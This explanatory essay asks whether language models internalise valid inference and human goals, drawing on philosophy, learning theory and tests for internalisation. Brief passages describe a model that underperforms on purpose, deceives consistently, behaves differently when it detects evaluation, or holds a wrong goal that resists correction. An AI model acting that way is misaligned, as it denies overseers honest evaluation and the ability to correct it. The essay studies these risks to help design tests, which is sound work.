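# Whether learning systems acquire valid inference and human goals without being told them

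## What it means to internalise a rule of inference or a goal

Large language models are neural networks trained on trillions of words of human writing. Developers adjust the network's parameters to improve its guesses about the next word, then train it further into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. During the prediction phase, which uses far more data than anything later, nobody gives the network a list of valid argument forms or a statement of what people want. Yet the models draw correct conclusions much of the time, and the assistants mostly act as if they shared common human aims such as honesty. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the models have taken on these standards or only reproduce their outward signs.

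Two invented cases illustrate the disagreement. In the first, a model trained only to predict text reads "If the blue lamp is on, the ferry is late. The blue lamp is on" and continues "So the ferry is late." Nobody set out to teach it modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from "if P then Q" and P. In the second, an assistant that handles a firm's letters is ordered to tell a supplier that the firm sent a payment on Monday, when it had sent none. The assistant declines, although its training contained no example about suppliers or late payments.

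People also get their logic and their scruples from other people, so where the rule and the honesty came from cannot settle whether the rule is the model's own or the honesty the assistant's own. It is more useful to look at how widely the behaviour extends and what produces it. The model might produce the ferry sentence through a general routine that works for any P and Q, or because it learned from thousands of similar passages in which the second half of an "if" sentence turns up again a line later. The assistant might refuse because it is disposed not to deceive people, or because this order resembles the scam letters it learned to refuse.

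An inferential standard is a norm that separates good reasoning from bad, such as deductive validity, coherent probabilities or calibration (the match between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right). A goal is a standing disposition to choose actions, across situations, for the sake of some outcome or principle. A system has internalised a standard or goal when something inside the system represents or implements it, and this makes the system follow it in new cases, under pressure and when following it means giving something up. Surface imitation is behaviour that matches the standard or goal only in cases that resemble the training data.

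### How much instruction each stage of training contains

The claim that nobody told a model a rule or goal is true of only some parts of the model's history. It helps to distinguish four levels of specification, from least to most explicit: ordinary human text only, rewarded outcomes, deliberate demonstrations, and stated rules.

Most companies keep their training data private, so the clearest view of it comes from an open project. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and publish the data for every stage of training. The table combines their account with the counts for the 7-billion-parameter version from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). A token is a word or a fragment of one.

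| Stage | What the learner receives | Amount | Level of specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers and other existing text | About 6 trillion tokens | Ordinary human text |
| Midtraining | Selected text on mathematics, code and general knowledge, plus instruction data and reasoning traces | 100 billion tokens | Ordinary text mixed with demonstrations |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good answers | About 2.2 million examples for the chat model | Deliberate demonstrations |
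| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers, one better than the other | About 200,000 pairs for the reasoning model, 260,000 for the chat model | Demonstrations by contrast |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | A verdict on the model's own attempts, mostly from an automatic check | About 105,000 prompts | Rewarded outcomes |

The last three rows together make up post-training. A base model is a model trained only on prediction. A reasoning trace is the series of written steps that a model produces, or learns from, before an answer.

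The midtraining row matters more than its size suggests, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces there to prepare the model for post-training. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore seen demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning before post-training begins. They also release a variant called RL-Zero, which skips fine-tuning and starts reinforcement learning directly from the same midtrained base, so it has seen those demonstrations too. The team removed overlaps between the reinforcement-learning prompts and the earlier data, which guards against leaked test answers but does not remove the habit of writing out steps.

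Pretraining exposes a network to more explicit rules than the table implies, because a large sample of human writing includes logic textbooks, sermons and codes of conduct. The network learns to predict these texts like any others, and nothing marks them as instructions addressed to it.

No row of the table consists of stated rules, but some companies do use them. Anthropic trains its Claude models with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and values it hopes they will have. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude models also use it to generate training material: conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The models therefore receive the same written principles as rules, demonstrations and preferences. A Claude model that refuses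 to lie to the supplier has had plenty of explicit instruction in honesty, and only the application to this supplier was untaught.

Developers order the training stages differently. Among the open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, Olmo 2 goes through fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in that order, while Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before preference tuning and ends with an added alignment stage. A finding about what reinforcement learning does therefore depends on the training the model had already received.

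### Knowing, following and being moved

A system knows a standard if it can state the standard or distinguish cases that meet it from cases that breach it. It follows the standard if its behaviour conforms because of the standard. It is moved by the standard if it treats conformity as a reason to act, so that it can still conform when other incentives favour a breach.

A confidence trickster knows the norms of honesty better than most people, and he follows them scrupulously for months while he earns a victim's trust. He does this for the money. Honesty is not his goal, although nobody could tell this from a record of his conduct during those months. Goals need the third condition because a goal is, by definition, something the agent acts for the sake of.

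Motive mostly matters less for inference than for goals. Someone who draws Q from P and "if P then Q", in every setting and with any content, reasons validly whether she does it for love of truth or to win a bet. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block reviews older arguments about behaviour and mind that show the asymmetry. A perfect actor could feign pain without feeling any, but it is much harder to see how an unintelligent system could perfectly feign intelligence, because pretending that well would seem to require intelligence. (Block goes on to describe a machine that does manage it, discussed below.) He also separates a disposition from a capacity. A machine that believed it had something to lose by acting intelligently would not be disposed to do so, yet it would keep the capacity. For inference, people usually want to know about the capacity, but a system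 that is capable of kindness and never acts kindly does not have kindness as a goal.

The "mostly" allows for two kinds of exception. First, a model might reason validly but give wrong answers on purpose to avoid the consequences of giving right ones. Second, a system may lose something by keeping to certain standards of inference. A calibrated system, for example, has to admit doubt to users who would prefer a confident answer. If training rewards approval, the system needs some motivation to stay calibrated, just as it does to stay honest.

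### Why neither rules nor examples settle it

Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) challenges the idea that the most explicit level of specification is also the safest, and that a system with the rules of logic written into it would have to reason well. The Tortoise picks two premises from a proof in Euclid and has Achilles write them in his notebook: (A) things that are equal to the same are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same. From these it follows that (Z) the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept C as well, and he does. But the step from A, B and C to Z now needs its own premise, (D), that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, then demands E.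 Months later the notebook holds a thousand and one entries, and the list is still growing.

Adding a rule of inference to an argument as another premise does not draw the conclusion. The reasoner still has to infer it, which is different from believing another sentence. Reciting modus ponens is therefore no evidence that a language model reasons by it, and a model may have a routine that carries out the rule even if it never saw the rule stated. The philosopher Peter Winch, in a passage quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, extended this point beyond logic, saying that explicit precepts can never sum up a form of human activity. If he is right, a written constitution cannot fully capture good conduct either, and something in the model must turn the constitution's sentences into choices.

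Examples have a different weakness, which Ludwig Wittgenstein raised and Saul Kripke sharpened in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's version. Suppose you have never dealt with numbers larger than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, you answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you always meant quaddition, a function that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so that to be consistent you should answer 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. If you protest that you had a general instruction in mind, the sceptic reinterprets its words in the same way. If you point to what you are disposed to answer, he redefines quaddition so that it departs from addition only where the numbers grow too large for you to have any disposition. Kripke considers an appeal to the simplicity of addition and rejects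 that as well. (The encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he expounds the argument as it struck him and does not endorse it.)

With a trained network, part of this puzzle can be tested, because an engineer can type in 68 + 57 and read the answer. Learners also have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some of the rules that fit their data over others, which strongly influences the rule they learn. But no finite set of trials excludes every deviant rule, and a list of what a network does doesn't show whether it is making mistakes or following a different rule. If it adds three-digit numbers correctly and gets twenty-digit numbers wrong, it could be doing addition badly or computing some other function perfectly.

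Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it, which also depends on memory and attention. Chomsky (1965) took as his subject an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and is free of memory limits, distractions and slips. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with a student who cheats in an exam and does well without the knowledge, and an anxious one who has the knowledge but fails. It argues that when researchers apply the distinction to language models, they almost always consider only the first possibility, that a model performs well without competence.

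Like an anxious student, a model can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of competence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses mistakes over the spelling of "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so its mistake is more a failure of perception than of reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models that cannot answer a false-belief test (a test of whether one grasps that another person holds a mistaken belief) in the required format, but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities they give to alternative completions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) had already proposed treating those probabilities in general as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as performance. This works for grammar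 but helps less with goals, because what a system does when asked is a large part of whether it has internalised a goal.

If every failure counts as an error of performance rather than a lack of competence, no result could ever show that competence is missing. A claim of hidden competence should therefore predict when the failure will go away. For example, if a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" can in fact count, it should get the answer right when given the letters one by one.

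The same performance can rest on very different competences, as it does when a student cheats. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a person who finds her way by following a rule about right turns. The rule stops working if one of the turns is blocked or if she is in another city.

Block's machine is the extreme case. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type within an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is vast but finite. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same after each later sentence, matching the whole conversation so far. Its replies are as good as a person's throughout the hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark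 in advance. He adds that a designed system with its own mechanisms for learning and problem-solving would have intelligence of its own, as children do despite all that their parents contribute.

Nobody will ever build Block's machine, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 strings of twenty words, and no network could store a full table. But a model could plausibly memorise a partial table of the common cases and improvise on the rest. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If that is right, wide enough behavioural testing could in principle establish whether a system has internalised a rule of inference, but not whether it has internalised a goal, because of the trickster.

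### Six tests

These puzzles suggest what would count as evidence of internalisation. The simplest test uses cases unlike anything in training. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) formalises this test for inference, using modus ponens as its example. Let *y* be a conclusion that follows from context *x* by the rule *r*. The model has "inferential invariance" for *r* if, for every such pair, it gives *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowance for error, and still does so when *x* is rewritten with its logic intact. The definition needs a set-up that makes the model choose a conclusion, since ordinary prose can continue in many ways after two premises. It also leaves open what produces the invariance.

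New cases show which of two rules a model learned only if the rules give different answers on them. The confound-then-deconfound test uses such cases, and it answers Kripke's problem as far as an experiment can. The experimenter trains the model on cases where two rules, *f* and *g*, give the same answer, then tests it without feedback on cases where they differ and counts how often it follows each. For inference, the training set might contain only valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. The test would then use valid arguments for absurd conclusions and invalid arguments for true ones. For goals, the honest answer might please the user in every training example and be unwelcome in every test case.

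The design works only if the learner can learn either rule, which the experimenter can check by training separate copies on cases that tell the two apart. A single run is weak evidence, because networks that differ only in their random starting values can learn different rules. A third rule that nobody thought of may also fit the results as well as *f* does. A pretrained model already has preferences, so the result reflects both its earlier training and the new examples. Outsiders studying a finished commercial model can do only the second half of the experiment, which is to find cases where two plausible rules diverge and observe what the model does.

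One test of whether a model has internalised a rule or goal is whether its conduct matches what it says. A researcher can ask the model what one should do in a situation, then put it in that situation and compare. Carroll's Tortoise fails this test because he assents to everything but never draws the conclusion. Agreement is only modest evidence of internalisation, since a careful, deceptive model would also act consistently. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows that the model's knowledge of the standard does not govern its conduct.

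The test that comes closest to showing what motivates a system is whether it keeps to a rule or goal when it stands to lose something by doing so, as when an honest report would forfeit the reward for a task or a valid conclusion contradicts what the user plainly hopes for. This is hard to test on systems that can recognise an evaluation, because a model that believes the loss is staged does not expect to lose anything.

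Another test is whether the standard persists under further training. Competence should stay fairly stable when performance changes, so a standard that disappears after a little fine-tuning on unrelated material was probably superficial. Enough training will overwrite anything, so the useful measure is how much training it takes to remove this behaviour compared with others. A goal that resists every attempt at correction is thoroughly internalised, but if it is the wrong goal, this is the worst possible result.

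The sixth test is whether an internal representation plays a causal role in behaviour. This is the test that Block's machine would fail, however well it talked. Researchers find a pattern of activity in the network that tracks the standard, alter it, and see whether behaviour changes in the way the standard implies. The alteration is essential because a correlation between the pattern and validity or honesty shows only that the information is present, which amounts at most to knowing the standard, not internalising it. Failing to find such a pattern proves little, since the representation may have a form that current methods miss.

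*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) gives a comparable list for testing whether an AI system has really taken on a worldview, in this case one called Simulation Theology. It defines internalisation as five measurable properties that must all hold. Observation invariance means that rates of deception and harm are low and do not depend on cues of being watched. Generalisation means that this holds far from the training cases and without the worldview's own vocabulary in the prompt. Belief–action coherence means that the model's measured credence predicts its choices, and that its behaviour changes when further training raises or lowers that credence. Robustness means that the model withstands rhetoric, incentives and fabricated messages that bring no new evidence. Representation means that the trained model differs internally from one that merely imitates the worldview's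 language.

Most of Habdank's definition overlaps with the six tests, and parts of it are stricter. A model's words and actions might agree by coincidence, but if its actions change when its beliefs change, that is causal evidence. Observation invariance is a valuable special case of deconfounding, because "be honest" and "be honest when someone is checking" coincide in any training process that checks everything. Robustness in Habdank's sense also requires the model to keep accepting legitimate correction, which guards against counting stubbornness as virtue. However, his definition has no counterpart to training on deliberately ambiguous examples or to seeing what survives later, unrelated training. His representation criterion requires that internals differ, which is weaker than requiring that they cause the behaviour. He calls all five criteria indicators rather than proof, and he would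 count a model that meets only the four behavioural ones as behaviourally aligned but unverified.

Researchers tend to interpret such evidence in one of three ways. Some think that learning to predict human text, followed by ordinary feedback, is enough to produce valid inference and roughly human goals, so models should pass most of these tests without special effort. Others, including Højer in the case of reasoning, think that models imitate patterns in their data and have no mechanism that enforces logic, so performance should fall as cases move further from the data. Still others think that models understand human goals without adopting them, so a model could describe what people want, act on it in unfamiliar cases, and abandon it once acting on it put the model at a disadvantage.

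## What theory says about learning valid inference from text

### Prediction without rules of logic

Højer claims that language models have no mechanism for enforcing logic. He bases this on a mathematical description of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in at most L tokens of context and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Mathematicians call this mapping from contexts to probability distributions a Markov kernel. To generate text, the model picks a token, adds it to the context and applies the mapping again. Each new token therefore depends only on the last L tokens, which makes the process a finite-order Markov chain.

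Training adjusts the kernel to give high probability to what people wrote, and this objective doesn't require logical consistency. A network could predict every training passage well and still change its conclusion when someone rewords an argument without altering its logic. Højer argues that any invariance a model shows is a by-product of its data, because neither the architecture nor the objective guarantees it.

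He is right that there is no guarantee, but the Markov description can't show that a model doesn't reason. A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions by explicit logical rules. If it accepts at most L symbols, it is also a Markov kernel, and it puts probability 1 on a valid conclusion. The description also leaves out how a network arrives at its probabilities. Unlike Block's machine, a network can't store a reply for every possible context, so it has to work out most predictions from what it learned on other contexts. It would be a Markov kernel whether it did that by applying a rule or by matching surface resemblances.

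The phrase "statistical regularity" is ambiguous in the same way. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) point out that if patterns at every level of abstraction count, then everything a model does is pattern matching. The claim worth testing is that models use only shallow patterns, such as which words tend to occur near each other. The researchers described the rules of invented languages to five models without giving any example sentences, and chose rules whose correct output is improbable in ordinary text. For every rule they report, at least one model clearly followed the description. This is evidence against the claim that models use only shallow patterns, but it doesn't establish that they reason validly.

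In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) extend the sceptical case from deduction to abduction, which is inference from an observation to a possible explanation. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn infers that it rained, then perhaps checks whether the street is wet too. They argue that a language model can produce the explanation, because human writing is full of explanations for wet lawns, but can't check it against the world. This is a fair point about a model that works from text alone. It applies less to deduction, where the model only has to check whether the conclusion follows from premises already in the context.

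### Form, meaning and what a speaker intends

An older objection is that a system can't reason with sentences it doesn't understand. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that text gives a learner only form, the strings of words, whereas meaning relates those strings to the world and to what speakers want to communicate. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchange messages. Bender and Koller argue that because the octopus never sees anything the people talk about, it cannot learn what the messages mean, however well it learns to predict them.

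Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turn part of this worry into a theorem. They treat the speaker's intended meaning M, the context C and the utterance U as random variables. The entropy H(M | U) measures how uncertain the meaning remains for someone who has only the utterance. It splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

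The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who shares the context. The second is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. From this they derive a ceiling on how often any decoder can recover the intended meaning from any representation of the utterance. If p is the probability of success and there is a finite number |M| of possible meanings, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1)

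where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The ceiling depends on the language and not on the learner, so more training data cannot raise it.

One of Cheng and Cotterell's tests uses Mandarin, whose speakers often leave out pronouns. After dinner, a speaker can ask "have chewing gum?" and the listener knows the speaker means "you". They took about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, a fifth of them with a missing pronoun, and trained decoders to recover the pronoun from the internal activity of six models. Under the theorem, the highest possible accuracy was about 93%. A crude baseline that copied the pronoun if it was present and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%, and the models did little better.

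The theorem assumes that speaker and listener share the same context, and that the listener gets a single utterance with no chance to ask what it meant. C also includes the earlier conversation, which a language model normally receives. Most importantly for reasoning, the theorem concerns recovering what a speaker had in mind. Someone who reads "If the blue lamp is on, the ferry is late. The blue lamp is on" may not know which lamp or ferry is meant, but can still tell that the ferry is late. Missing context does harm inference when the premises are ambiguous. But when an argument spells out its premises, a limit on recovering intentions is weak evidence about whether a system can tell what follows from them.

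### Reading entailment off probabilities

Text seldom labels an argument invalid, which seems to make valid inference much harder to learn. As Cheng and Cotterell recount, E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner who sees only grammatical sentences can't in general be sure of finding the right grammar. A learner that estimates probabilities can also use a string's rarity as evidence.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, apply this idea to logic. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is. They reason that speakers choose sentences partly for what the sentences mean, so logical relations between sentences affect how often they occur together.

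In their simplest model, a speaker picks at random among the sentences she believes. Suppose John has zero, one, two or three cats, with equal probability, and the language has three sentences: "John has no cat", "John has a cat" and "John has at least two cats". The speaker can also stop, which counts as a fourth sentence that is always true. If John has two or three cats, three of the four options are true, so she picks each of those with probability 1/3. If he has none or one, two are true, so the probability is 1/2 each.

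John has two or three cats half the time, and when he does, she says "at least two cats" and then "a cat" with probability 1/9, so the overall probability is ½ × 1/9 = 1/18. She says "at least two cats" twice with the same probability, because "a cat" is true whenever "at least two cats" is. She also says "a cat" and then "at least two cats" with probability 1/18, but she says "a cat" twice with probability 17/144, about twice as often, because she can also do that when John has only one cat. Someone who knew nothing about cats or numbers could therefore use these frequencies to work out which sentence entails the other.

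Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes what linguists call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice: they try to tell the listener something new and to keep the effort low. For such speakers, *x* entails *y* if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*, and p(x$) is the probability that a text consists of *x* and then ends. p(yy) and p(y$) are the same quantities with *y* in place of *x*. Each side therefore compares the probability of continuing with *y* to the probability of stopping.

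Let *x* be "John has at least two cats" and *y* be "John has a cat". Suppose that speakers who have just said *y* repeat it once for every fifty times they stop, so the right side is 1/50. The repetition tells the listener nothing new and is rare only because it takes effort. Saying *y* after *x* also tells the listener nothing new and takes the same effort, so the left side is 1/50 too. If *y* were "One of them is orange", it would tell the listener something new after *x*, so speakers would say it there more often than they would repeat it, and the two sides would differ.

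An erratum qualifies the "only if" half of the theorem. Two sentences can also satisfy the equation if they nearly contradict each other. In that case *y* is false in most situations where *x* is true but very informative in the few where both are true, and the two effects can cancel.

Even without that complication, applying the formula with raw counts would be impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimate that four-word sentences would require about 10^10 training sentences, roughly the number used to train the 2020 model GPT-3. Each additional word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would require about 10^17. A language model might do better by generalising from common sentences to rare ones. In a toy language with seven utterances, a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts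 did.

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on natural sentences, using models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They subtracted the logarithm of the equation's right side from the logarithm of its left side. The theory predicts a score near zero for entailed pairs and a higher one for the rest. On four large collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished the two groups better than chance, but entailed pairs scored higher, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This reversed test worked better with models that predicted text better.

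Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to explain this. An entailed sentence often reuses words from its premise, but the reversed test also worked on pairs built to isolate single constructions. For example, "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", even though each repeats one name from the premise. On sentences with "and" and "or", however, the original test worked better than the reversed one, and nobody has fully explained why.

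The assumption most likely to be at fault is that speakers avoid redundancy. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that the preceding five sentences already entail. They found that these made up 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and as much as 1.88% in a news collection. On a conservative estimate, Gricean speakers would produce them less than once in 20,000 sentences. Some of these sentences repeat a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer complains of finding a lemon in a beer and adds "Not an orange- a lemon." Others sum up or draw a conclusion. For example, a Wikipedia passage gives reasons why an extinct reptile-like animal can't belong to one group, then infers that it probably belongs to another.

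A version of the theory that allows for repetition still predicted the wrong sign. Allowing for explanations helped more. If premises make a conclusion easier to take in, speakers have a reason to state it even though it adds no information. The paper calls this account preliminary and acknowledges that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also have produced the reversal.

Contrary to the prediction, writers often state conclusions that their readers could infer. In one way this makes inference easier to learn from text, because a model trained to predict the next sentence gets direct practice at drawing those conclusions. If writers always left them out, the model would have to learn logic from what is missing.

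### Imitating someone who thinks aloud

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept that the name "stochastic parrot" suited earlier language models. Bender and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for a system that recombines words without understanding them. Kempt and Lavie think it no longer fits models that write a reasoning trace before answering. Such a model imitates a person thinking aloud, but it can also use what it has written, detect a mistake and try another route. They argue that if this solves problems the model couldn't solve in one step, the imitation is a form of reasoning. They concede that it lacks grounding in experience and common sense, which makes it brittle.

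Højer, like Kempt and Lavie, cites a proof that transformers can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write intermediate steps. Kempt and Lavie see this as a difference in kind, while Højer sees only a more expressive predictor. Evidence about the steps is more useful for deciding between these views. Højer cites a 2025 result that nonsensical steps can still improve accuracy on some tasks, so the gain on those tasks can't come from the logic of the steps.

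The reply also supports a narrower claim than its title suggests, because the models that Kempt and Lavie defend were shown step-by-step solutions and rewarded for correct answers. If they are right, imitation followed by feedback can produce reasoning, but this doesn't show that ordinary text is enough.

### How a learner chooses between two rules

Even text full of correct conclusions fits many different rules, just as every sum in Kripke's puzzle fits both addition and quaddition. The learner's inductive bias has to decide between them. Bayes' theorem gives the standard way to describe how it does so:

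posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how strongly the learner favours one rule over another before seeing any data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the first rule divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the data. A common prior halves a rule's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, so simpler rules start with higher probability.

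In an idealised example, a learner follows Bayes' theorem exactly and considers only two candidates, a valid rule of inference and a keyword shortcut that accepts a conclusion if it contains certain words. The shortcut is 20 bits simpler, so it starts with an advantage of 2^20, or about a million to one. The two give the same answers in 99% of cases, which leave the odds unchanged. In the remaining 1%, the rule gives the correct answer a probability of about 1 and the shortcut gives it 1/100, so each such case multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by about 100.

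| Disagreeing cases seen | Examples needed on average | Odds, rule to shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 to 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 to 10,486 |
| 2 | 200 | 1 to 105 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.95 to 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 95 to 1 |

Three disagreeing cases leave the odds near even, and a fourth tips them clearly against the shortcut, so the learner needs roughly 400 examples. A random sample of 400 will still contain fewer than four disagreeing cases a little over 40% of the time. Examples on which both rules agree don't change the odds, so if the training data contain no disagreeing cases, the learner will still favor the shortcut after a million examples.

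How rarely the two rules disagree matters far more than how much simpler the shortcut is. If the shortcut were 40 bits simpler, it would start with an advantage of a trillion to one, but seven disagreeing cases would overcome it. If the rules disagreed in only one case in a million, overcoming even the original 20-bit advantage would take about four million examples.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of compression. It scores a rule by adding the bits needed to describe it to the bits needed to encode whatever it predicts badly, and the lowest total wins. In the example, the valid rule takes 20 more bits to describe, but each case where the two rules disagree adds about 6.6 bits to the shortcut's total, so the valid rule has the lower total from the fourth such case on. In the paper's partly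 synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the order this calculation predicts. More data didn't always help, because a complex feature can be unreliable too, and with less data a network may never learn it.

### Whether simplicity favours logic

Some bias is unavoidable in learning. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over every conceivable problem, no learning method does better than any other. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that this matters little in practice because real problems are not a random sample of conceivable ones. It measures the simplicity of data by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces them. Almost no possible data sets can be produced by a program much shorter than the data, but those people care about usually can, so a learner biased towards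 simplicity has an advantage on them.

The best evidence that neural networks have such a bias comes from small problems. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 such functions. They first set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

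Next, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked among those at random would do no better than chance on the test half. The networks did much better when the target function was simple. Starting the networks with larger random parameters weakened their simplicity bias, and performance on simple targets fell. Both kinds of network failed on very complex targets.

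The networks with the strong bias most often settled on a function simpler than the target, which matters for the 20-bit example. If the target is a valid rule of inference and a slightly simpler function fits the same training cases, this bias favours the wrong function, and networks do learn shortcuts in experiments.

A learner that favours simple rules may not favour modus ponens, even though it takes only one line to write down. That line is enough only for a reader who can already recognise an "if" sentence in all its wordings, match its first half to another premise and ignore the subject matter. A network has to learn to do all of that, whereas a shortcut such as "accept conclusions that repeat words from the premises" requires much less. Simplicity also depends on what the learner can easily represent, and a rule that is short in logical notation may take many parameters to encode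 in a network.

A large and varied body of text might nevertheless favour valid inference, because one general rule can be simpler than a separate shortcut for every topic. Suppose that each shortcut works for only one topic and takes 10 bits to describe, while the general rule takes 2,000. (These numbers are invented.) For a learner that sees twenty topics, the shortcuts take 200 bits in total and are much simpler than the rule. With a thousand topics they take 10,000 bits, so the rule is the simpler account of the data. A single shortcut that works tolerably across all topics could still be favoured over the rule.

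### What ideal learners leave open

The entailment theorem assumes that the model has every probability exactly right. Training pushes a real model to be accurate on average, and so mainly on common kinds of text. The formula needs p(yy), the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row, which is usually tiny. As Merrill and colleagues themselves warned, a model can get this probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its training score.

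They also prove a more general result that doesn't assume Gricean speakers. If a difference in meaning changes the probability of some text, an ideal model's probabilities contain enough information to recover that difference. The proof gives no method for doing so, and there may be no practical one.

Neither result shows that the model uses the information. A researcher can use the formula to combine four probabilities and find out whether *x* entails *y*, but the network itself may not make that comparison when a user asks whether *y* follows.

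The Bayesian account is also idealised, because it describes a learner that weighs every candidate rule, while a real network reaches a single setting of its parameters through many small adjustments. Mingard and colleagues found that their trained networks behaved much as the Bayesian calculation predicted, but those networks had only 128 possible inputs. Nobody has made a comparable calculation for a large language model.

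Finally, an ideal language model is one that best predicts what people write. The 20-bit example assumed that the training data always gave the correct answer, but human text contains fallacies. If half the writers who face a tempting invalid argument accept it, a perfect predictor will give acceptance a probability of one half. The valid rule alone would predict this text badly, because it gives almost no probability to the mistakes. To predict well, a model must capture both valid reasoning and when people depart from it, and training for prediction alone does not favor the valid answer when someone asks a question.

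## What theory says about learning goals from human behaviour

People make mistakes in pursuing their goals, just as they do in reasoning. A logician can spot a bad argument without knowing anything about the person who made it. But to tell which of someone's actions were mistakes, an observer has to know what that person wanted, and the usual way to find out is to look at their actions.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

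Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what people want from what they do. Most assume that people choose well, apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption.

One model of a person has two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. The planner, p, includes all her biases and errors, and turns R into a policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation. A planner and reward function together fit her if p(R) = π, and the observer sees only π.

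Suppose Mira takes the stairs to her office from Monday to Thursday and the lift on Friday. Three much cruder explanations fit this behaviour as well as the natural one, which is that she wants exercise but gives in to tiredness at the end of the week.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Mira | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | R: 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does | Leave her alone |
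| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −R | She always does what she least wants | Make her do the opposite |
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | 0 | She wants nothing | Nothing helps or harms her |

The anti-rational pair fits because its two minus signs cancel. If −p is the planner that treats any reward R as p treats −R, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Negating both the planner and the reward in the natural explanation gives one in which Mira wants to avoid exercise but is bad at avoiding it except on Fridays.

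More observation can't show which reward function is Mira's. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, and every pair of planner and reward function that fits reproduces that policy exactly. By contrast, a learner choosing between a valid rule of inference and a keyword shortcut needs only a few cases where the two disagree. The observer can't play safe either, because whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits Mira's behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

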